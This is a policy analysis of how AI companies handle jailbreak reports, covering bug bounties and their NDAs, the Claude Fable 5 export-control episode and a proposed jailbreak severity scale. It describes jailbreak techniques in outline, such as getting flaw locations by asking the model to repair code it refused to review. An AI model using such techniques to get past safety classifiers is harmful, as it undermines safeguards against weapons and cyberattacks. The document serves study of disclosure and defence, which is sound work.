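*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. The researchers, at the University of Edinburgh, took the companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market-research firm. They searched each company's website, the main bounty platforms and the standard files in which websites list security contacts. They also used archived pages to trace how the policies changed up to August 2025.

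They found that 40 per cent of the companies ran a paid bounty programme and 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address or similar channel, and 96 had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws.

The study sorts the companies into three profiles: 46 are proactive, meaning they explain how to report at least some AI flaws; 115 are silent, with policies that do not mention AI; and 103 are restrictive. The last label is a little misleading, since only seven of the 103 expressly refused reports about AI and the other 96 had no reporting channel. Silent companies do not necessarily refuse AI reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI flaws.

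Piao and colleagues also counted how often policies included or excluded particular flaws:

| Kind of flaw | Times included | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model stealing | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that expose customers' data or the vendor's own property. They excluded hallucinations and jailbreaks most often as a share of mentions. Only three of the 264 companies explicitly listed jailbreaks as eligible. The counts are small, so one company's change of policy could shift a percentage considerably.

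These exclusions cover much of the harm that reaches the news. Piao and colleagues matched 320 reported AI incidents to companies in their sample and found that about 41 per cent involved discrimination, toxic content or misinformation. Only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Journalists and the public supply most of the reports in the incident database, so it probably overstates visible problems such as false news and misses security flaws that companies fix quietly.

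The researchers recommend that companies provide a way to report bad answers and keep track of them. They do not conclude that companies should pay for every one, and they point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter.

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its first bounty programme, launched in 2023, because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Other companies gave similar reasons in the policies that Piao and colleagues read. Eight said that some AI flaws had no demonstrated security impact, seven that the behaviour was expected, and five that nobody could reproduce the behaviour reliably.

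Google said it rejected jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because complete mitigation may be infeasible. The first reason is reasonable when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but someone who uses an answer to make a weapon can harm other people.

Google's second reason is consistent with what researchers have found since 2023, but it is an argument against promising a complete fix. A company can still use a report to make the attack harder, as Anthropic did with many-shot jailbreaking.

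The work involved may also deter companies. A bounty that accepted every jailbreak would attract many variations on known tricks, and the company would have to judge the model's answer to each one. The judges at Generative Red Team 2 had this problem after half a day, with only one modest model to cover.

Google, Microsoft and Meta nevertheless have detailed terms for other AI flaws. By August 2025 Microsoft had updated its AI terms more often than any other company in the study, mainly to revise its rewards and how it evaluated reports. Microsoft publishes separate severity ratings for AI systems and accepts reports of inputs that reliably make a model produce a highly unexpected output. Meta explains when it reduces a payment, such as when a flaw gives only limited internal access. Nine companies in the study paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, though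 none paid more than its top reward for conventional flaws.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's content from any vulnerability programme they run. Google tells people to use the feedback functions in its products, and SpaceXAI gives a separate email address for safety problems.

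### Anthropic's classifier bounty

Anthropic made jailbreaks fit a bounty programme by asking people to attack a particular safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers follow a written list of permitted and forbidden content and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In spring 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited testers to attack an unreleased version of the system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, up from $15,000 in the previous year's programme. People from that programme took part, and others with jailbreaking experience could apply. Anthropic limited the number of participants so that it could give timely feedback.

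The test ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4, then its latest model. It also began accepting reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or other public sites. When it announced these changes, Anthropic did not say how many jailbreaks the testers had found.

By March 2026 this had become a permanent programme with a top reward of $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), people apply through a form, and those Anthropic accepts receive an invitation on HackerOne. They get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers, and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays more the more detailed and accurate the answers are.

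The bounty removes much of the vagueness that led companies to exclude jailbreaks. It specifies the system to attack and the questions to use, and it concerns harm serious enough that a single success matters. Anthropic can also fix the flaws people find by retraining a classifier, without retraining Claude. But this approach works only for a narrow subject, and a universal jailbreak that yields advice on fraud but no biological information does not qualify.

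### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI opened applications for a bounty on jailbreaks that got answers to ten biological and chemical safety questions (OpenAI, 2025). It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got all ten answers on its own, starting from a new chat for each question, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten with several prompts. OpenAI invited trusted biology testers and considered other applicants.

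In the next contest, for GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) kept the prizes but required that the prompt not trigger moderation, so an attacker had to get past both the model's refusals and the checks around it. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI cut the questions to five and dropped the chemical ones (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

The number of questions makes a large difference. Suppose a prompt has an 80 per cent chance of getting an answer to each question, independently of the others. It has an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10) of getting answers to all ten in one run, but a 33 per cent chance (0.8^5) of getting answers to all five if there are only five. The GPT-5.5 contest may still have been harder, since OpenAI had also changed the model and may have strengthened the safeguards.

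In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the GPT-5.5 contest would become a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000:

| Programme | Model | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Universal jailbreak on weapons topics | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, from September 2025 | GPT-5 | One prompt, ten questions, no moderation | $25,000 |
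| Anthropic, terms of March 2026 | Latest model | Universal jailbreak on biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, April to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | One prompt, five questions, no moderation | $25,000, then $50,000 |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreak of a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

A universal biology jailbreak can earn more than OpenAI's usual maximum for a critical security flaw, but only half of what an exceptional flaw can earn. Under the rules of the earlier contests, OpenAI promised the full prize only to the first winner. It could give smaller awards at its discretion to anyone who succeeded later.

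OpenAI's July announcement does not give the results of the earlier contests or explain the higher reward. The company may have raised it because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because too few skilled people were applying. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that outsiders cannot see which reports OpenAI accepted for its public safety bounty, or why. They therefore cannot tell whether few people are looking or the company is interpreting the bounty's scope narrowly to save money.

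### What participants agree to keep secret

Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Members of Anthropic's programme may say publicly that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may keep, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

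OpenAI's first three biology bounties placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under an NDA. Unlike an ordinary embargo, the published terms give no date from which participants may speak.

Secrecy of this kind is also common in private bounties for ordinary software. HackerOne treats private programmes as confidential by default and advises anyone who intends to publish to stay out of them. In its public programmes, however, one setting makes a report of a fixed flaw public within 30 days if neither side objects. Another requires the company's approval, but the finder may publish if the company ignores a formal request for 180 days, unless the programme's policy forbids it.

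Anthropic's general policy for outsiders, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, is much closer to coordinated disclosure. In it, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and problems with their responses. Anthropic invites people to email reports of jailbreaks, but does not clearly extend the policy's promises about replies and legal action to them. OpenAI's terms were clearer on this point in 2024. The company refused to pay for most model problems but expressly promised safe harbour to people who studied them within its rules.

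A researcher with a biological jailbreak can email Anthropic without signing anything, but forgoes any reward. Researchers who apply for the bounty give up control over publication.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They accept that companies need to keep dangerous prompts from spreading, but argue that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public. They cite Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it might not pay them.

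They also object that the companies grade reports in private. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to play down a successful jailbreak, and the finder has no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic's terms partly support this criticism, because they refer to an internal grading rubric and leave the decision to Anthropic alone. OpenAI's requirement that one prompt succeed on every question makes the result less open to dispute, though the company still decides whether an answer counts.

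Unanswered reports are their most serious concern. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One case cannot show how often xAI ignores reports, and the company may have acted without telling him. But a report this serious deserved at least a question from a person, and he had no way of knowing whether anyone had read it.

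Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence. If a company records that someone warned it about a danger and the danger later causes harm, a victim's lawyers could use the record as evidence of negligence. The incentive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that it explains what happened at xAI.

Unlike most finders, Gleave personally knows staff at several of the companies. Even so, he writes that while companies listen to FAR.AI, they dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI could gain from a larger role for outside testers, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check what he and Barton-Cooper write about the NDAs against the published terms.

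They overstate their case when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to send a biological jailbreak. Anthropic gives an email address for such reports, and it has since opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no NDA. An email address is still a weak substitute for a process with an acknowledgement, a named contact and a deadline, as Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI shows.

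### Secrecy and long-term fixes

There is a strong case for keeping the prompts and answers secret. A working biological jailbreak could help someone cause mass harm, and the answers may be dangerous even after the company has blocked the prompt. An attacker could learn from the test questions which information the company considers most useful for a weapon. Companies also have a reason to keep a jailbreak secret after fixing it, because a variation on it may still work.

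These reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. A company could disclose that testers found two universal jailbreaks in a model, and that blocking them took three weeks, without revealing how to produce either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. It would also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want companies to publish their grading rubrics and to keep bounties open all year for a wider range of harms.

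Google says that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for content problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by a "fix". A clear report can help a company block a particular technique sooner, and attackers could otherwise keep using a known jailbreak while Google does its long-term work. But individual reports will not produce a model that no prompt can jailbreak.

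Google's feedback functions are poorly suited to reporting universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the functions and found that a user can mark a single answer as unsafe but cannot explain the method that produced it. The report therefore leaves out the most important information. The form for reporting illegal content includes a warning that Google may take no action.

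### What confidentiality does to research papers

An academic who wins one of these bounties may have nothing to publish. A paper on a new attack has to explain the method and report how often it worked, and OpenAI's first three non-disclosure agreements for these bounties covered findings as well as prompts. By contrast, "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) omitted only two numbers at OpenAI's request.

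USENIX Security allows authors to withhold dangerous material, but this would not help researchers who have promised not to describe a method to anyone outside the bounty programme, because reviewers could not see the method to assess it. The researchers could ask the company for permission to publish, but the company would then control whether, when and in what form a criticism of its product appeared, and independent research is useful partly because companies do not control its conclusions.

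This probably affects who applies. Professional bounty hunters may be content with $50,000, but a doctoral student may need a paper more than a prize that only one person is certain to win. The student can instead study the public version of the model, report the flaw by email and publish after a wait. The student then keeps the right to publish but gets no payment or free access, and perhaps no safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty but thought signing an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask".

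The companies may therefore lose some of the people most likely to invent new techniques. Other defenders are also worse off. If a bounty participant had discovered the 2023 search method under Anthropic's current terms, Anthropic could have used it to improve its classifiers, but developers of open models might not have learned of it until someone else found it.

### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

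An NDA with one company is a particular problem when the same jailbreak works on other companies' models. Anthropic's disclosure policy encourages researchers to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict those reports. But its bounty terms forbid participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether they may warn other companies. Read literally, the bounty terms require participants to get permission first.

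Someone who belongs to both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes might find a prompt that defeats both companies' safeguards. After submitting it to one company, they could need that company's permission to tell the other, even though both would want the report and have offered to pay for it.

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder decides which vendors to warn, as Anthropic did with many-shot jailbreaking. In a bounty programme, the company running it makes that decision, and it may have little commercial reason to warn its rivals.

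The companies can still warn one another through an information-sharing agreement arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, and propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers at once.

Piao and colleagues note that when a business builds a product on another company's model, a finder may not know whose model it is, and so may not know where to send a report. They recommend that such businesses either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose which AI services they use. A finder who has signed an NDA with the developer may know that the product is vulnerable but be unable to tell the business that sells it.

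## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of its safeguards, Amazon had told the US government, and the government had imposed export controls on the model. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used such controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

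### Release, withdrawal and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to defend computer systems.

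On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic staff, because American export rules treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

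Anthropic and the government negotiated for over two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, and Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### A request to repair code

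The most detailed public description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug-bounty specialist who runs Luta Security. Anthropic sent her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote about it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on Luta Security's website, and believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her.

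The Amazon researchers used open-source code with flaws already listed in the CVE register, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused when they asked it to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

According to Anthropic's account, Fable also wrote code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw. This fits Moussouris's description, since a script that tests a repair may have to try the attack to see whether it still works. But it sounds more serious than Anthropic's first statement, issued on the night of the order, in which the company described the results as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

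A model has to locate a flaw to repair it, so an attacker can learn where the flaw is by asking for a repair. Moussouris concluded that nobody could meaningfully prevent this without making the model less useful to defenders, who need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She did not think the technique bypassed the safeguards.

Anthropic regarded Amazon's technique as a bypass, though a minor one. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic, the technique bypassed the blocking of some requests within this margin but did not elicit the dangerous behaviour beyond it. The technique was a jailbreak because Fable produced output that Anthropic had meant to block, but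 that does not establish how dangerous it was.

### Who heard about it first

Anthropic probably had the report before the government did. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune investigation (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), says that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. This account of the calls comes from two people familiar with Amazon.

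Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the approach sound less accidental. It says Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report, and at least five other unnamed companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan relays a third version from Politico, whose source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

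None of these accounts gives the date Amazon told Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, wrote on 15 June that the date was unclear, and Anthropic's later timeline omits it. Moussouris's post partly supports Amazon's version, because it suggests that she had the report before anyone expected an export order. But if Amazon began testing Fable only after its release on Tuesday, Anthropic had at most two days before Jassy spoke to officials.

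Amazon chose whom to tell about the finding, the government decided how quickly to act, and the public learned of the finding through Anthropic's announcement and reporters' sources. No conference decided when or how it became known. A conference can reject a paper whose authors did not warn the vendor, but it has no comparable influence over a company that takes its findings directly to the White House.

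Amazon was also an unusual finder. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, belonged to Project Glasswing, and had a chief executive who could speak to the treasury secretary within hours. The sender of a report can affect how much attention it gets more than its contents do. Barton-Cooper, for example, received an automated reply when he emailed xAI about a chemical-weapons jailbreak.

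### The dispute over 12 June

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's version in a post that Nolan describes. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order. The Decoder reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had called a meeting of senior officials, and that the government then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

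A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source thought the order would not have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

People close to Anthropic describe a much more sudden demand. One told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not explain. According to the same report, Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and officials had not objected. The company argued that the technique was simple and worked on other models too. In a statement that Herrera and Nolan quote, it warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

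In both accounts, Anthropic argued against withdrawal until the formal order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. The accounts differ on how long the discussions had lasted and what the company knew. In its published timeline, Anthropic does not answer the charge that Amodei refused to fix the problem. In any case, the company could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so withdrawal was the only demand it could have met in time.

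The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military use of its models, though Sacks denied this was connected to the order.

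Anthropic's decision to consult Moussouris may have made matters worse. Asking an outside specialist to assess a disputed flaw is sensible, and she had served on government cybersecurity bodies. But Kahn cites an Axios report that the administration considered her a "radical Democrat", and officials who already distrusted the company apparently saw her involvement as a provocation.

### What outsiders checked

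Anthropic's main defence was that Fable had given Amazon nothing that other models couldn't. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It says every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar argument about other models in general. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report, so the letter does not independently confirm Anthropic's tests.

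Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined Fable's safeguards before the US lifted the controls. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* claims that CAISI also verified Anthropic's figure for the new classifier, but Anthropic does not attribute the figure to CAISI. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* includes a statement in which Lutnick mentions working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable but gives no test results.

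| Claim | Who makes it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Fable refused to review code but agreed to fix it | Amazon's researchers | Moussouris read their report but does not describe repeating the tests |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | Anthropic | None known |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the safeguards, but has not been shown to have confirmed the figure |
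| Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Sacks and unnamed officials | None known |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources quoted by Semafor | None known; Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it |

Even if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are accurate, they show only that those models could find the flaws Amazon used. Those flaws were either already known or planted by Amazon's researchers, and may have been easy to find. The tests do not show whether the same request would have made Fable reveal harder flaws that only it could find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. A proper test would apply the technique to code whose flaws the weaker models had failed to find.

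### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent applies only to the technique in the Amazon report. In the remaining cases, the company expects any information that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. It has not published a figure for other ways of making the same request, which matters because Amazon's researchers succeeded by rewording a request that Fable had refused. A trained classifier should recognise more variations than the filters companies used against published suffixes in 2023, but a high score on one technique does not measure how many more.

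When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. In the company's own tests, that model could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, so the classifier does little to stop people from getting the results that Amazon reported. Its value depends on whether it stops them from using Fable to find vulnerabilities that are harder to detect.

It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic admits. Users complained within days that Fable had become more restrictive, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Moussouris was therefore partly right, since Anthropic could block the technique, but only by making the model less useful for the defensive work she had described.

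The classifier is also hard to reconcile with the policy that Anthropic published soon after Fable's return. The policy divides computer-security requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have little defensive value. High-risk uses include developing exploits and breaking into systems, which professional testers do with permission. The policy treats finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, and repairing simple or known flaws as benign. Anthropic wants to allow benign requests and many low-risk ones, but the new classifier targets a technique that, by Anthropic's own account, involved only routine defensive work.

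Government officials had reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Resilient Cyber describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, published the proof the same month. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The proof suggests that a government will never restore a model if it waits until nobody can jailbreak it. Companies can still make attacks much harder, because the proof does not show that every bypass will be easy to find or dangerous.

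Officials also had reason to expect jailbreaks of Fable before Amazon called. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Fable's model card described a jailbreak by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. This result did not stop the release. The government and Anthropic both needed a way to judge which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify intervention.

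### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale for this purpose in early July, after working on it with its Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

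| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts | Attackers can already get the same help elsewhere |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique can quickly turn it into an attack | The attacker needs many retries and great skill with language models |
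| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produced work that impressed an expert hacker but took weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

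Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, unless capability gain is 0, in which case they rate the jailbreak CJS-0. They can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if no mitigation was likely soon, or if the jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique was unreliable.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, in which a website visitor slips commands into the site's database, gets CJS-0 because common tutorials contain the same thing.

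### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, to show how a score can change. Log4j is a component that many programs use to record events. An attacker could type a specially written line into a website's search box, for example, and run commands on the server once Log4j recorded the line. According to Rapid7, the developers released a fixed version on 10 December 2021, and the flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

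If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other model or tool could, the attacker would have learned of an unknown flaw in a huge number of systems, so the capability gain and the CJS level would have been high. Today the flaw is famous and scanners detect it, so using a jailbreak to find it would give a capability gain of 0 and a level of CJS-0, although the model would have done the same thing in both cases.

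The CVSS score stays at 10 because it measures what an attacker could do to a system that still has the flaw, while CJS measures how much help the jailbreak adds. The difference is sensible because a company deciding how urgently to retrain a classifier needs to know what the classifier would keep from attackers. CJS also allows a dangerous jailbreak to score above zero, which CVSS may not.

### Weaknesses of the scale

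If Anthropic's results are right, the Amazon finding at the center of the June dispute had a capability gain of 0 and belongs at CJS-0 on the scale, even though newspapers have printed the request and anyone can type it. Officials who believed the technique unlocked dangerous abilities would have given it a higher capability gain, and its simplicity and publicity would then have raised the total further. With the scale, both sides would have seen that they needed to compare Fable with other models, but they could not have used it to decide whose comparison to trust.

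That is a serious weakness when the developer makes the comparison. Anthropic had filed to go public and wanted its model back on the market, so it had a strong interest in a low score. The rule against lowering a score does not remove this conflict, because the developer can make the initial assessment. It would decide which flaws to test, which other models to try and how closely their answers had to match.

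Vendors also score their own flaws under CVSS, and they do not always understate them. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the National Vulnerability Database did. But both published the values behind their scores, so outsiders could see why they disagreed. CJS has no comparable second scorer. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies it is used to judge will lack credibility. It proposes that an independent body take over the scale, preferably OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that scoring project and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection to self-grading does not depend on which body takes over.

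The moving baseline also means that every score could fall even as attackers gain more ways to get help. Several companies could release models that can all find a dangerous kind of flaw and whose safeguards can all be bypassed. If assessors count what the other models do after a jailbreak as already available, each company can give its own jailbreak a score of 0 because attackers could use a competitor's model. The 2023 suffix paper's argument that other jailbreaks were already circulating had the same weakness, since steps that each seem to add little risk can together add a great deal.

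The discoverability score also creates a problem for people who report jailbreaks. A technique scores 0 if it took months to find or if a trusted finder has kept it secret. That is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but an attacker could still discover the same technique. Companies may treat a confidential report as less urgent because the finder behaved responsibly. If the finder then publishes to put pressure on the company, the jailbreak by definition becomes more severe.

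Resilient Cyber criticises the CJS scale for leaving out where the model is running. A technique would get the same score whether it jailbroke a customer-service chatbot, which could say something harmful, or an agent with control of a company's servers, which could cause damage directly. CVSS base scores have a similar limitation, and CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a method that gives more weight to circumstances. A company using CJS would have to add its own assessment of what the jailbroken model could reach.

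CNAS proposed a different set of four measures a few days before Anthropic announced its own. Two of them, the range of requests a jailbreak works on and how dangerous the unlocked content is, largely match Anthropic's. The third, diffusion, is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for only one exchange or also through a long task that the model carries out on its own. CJS has no separate axis for depth. CNAS wanted government agencies to do the scoring, which would prevent companies from grading themselves, but in June the government was a party to the dispute.

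Anthropic asked academics, companies, civil society and governments for criticism of the scale. Nearly five months later, in late November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft. The scale also still covered only computer security, so it had no score for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

### Reporting a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic

When Fable returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. In its announcements, Anthropic mentions neither a reward nor an NDA like the one in its biology bounty, and it does not say when researchers may publish or whether they need permission first. Someone planning a conference paper would need to settle this with the company before submitting a report.

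Anthropic also promised to set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It set no deadline for fixing jailbreaks that it scores as less severe.

HackerOne joined Project Glasswing on 10 July and began using Mythos 5 in its own defences (HackerOne, 2026). This connection with Anthropic would be a greater concern if HackerOne settled disputes between finders and Anthropic, but Anthropic reviews the submissions itself.

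Jailbreak reports sent to Anthropic may now also reach the government. In its settlement with the government, Anthropic agreed to notify officials when it identifies significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. It will also take part in a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Officials are therefore less likely to first hear of a serious flaw from another company's chief executive. But a researcher who reports a jailbreak privately to Anthropic now has to consider what the government might do with the information.

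### Pliny's decision to stay silent

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had claimed in June that he had bypassed Fable's safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, which relays reporting by SecurityWeek, describes his posts about sensitive computer-security and chemistry topics. Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak. Pliny also posted what he presented as Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Anthropic publishes these instructions itself and does not treat their exposure as a security risk.

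On 24 July, about three weeks after Fable's return, Pliny said he would withhold a universal jailbreak technique because he feared that models would be banned. His fear was understandable, because Amazon's finding was much narrower than a universal jailbreak, by Anthropic's account, and every user had still lost access to Fable for more than two weeks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had warned in June that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. Pliny's statement suggests that the order could also make independent finders less open.

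His silence would keep the technique from people who could not have found it themselves, but also from developers who could train a classifier on it, unless he told them privately. Under Anthropic's new commitments, a private report of a significant jailbreak could reach the same officials whose reaction he feared. Outsiders cannot check an unreleased technique, and Anthropic had already disputed his June claims, so it remains uncertain whether the universal jailbreak worked as he described.

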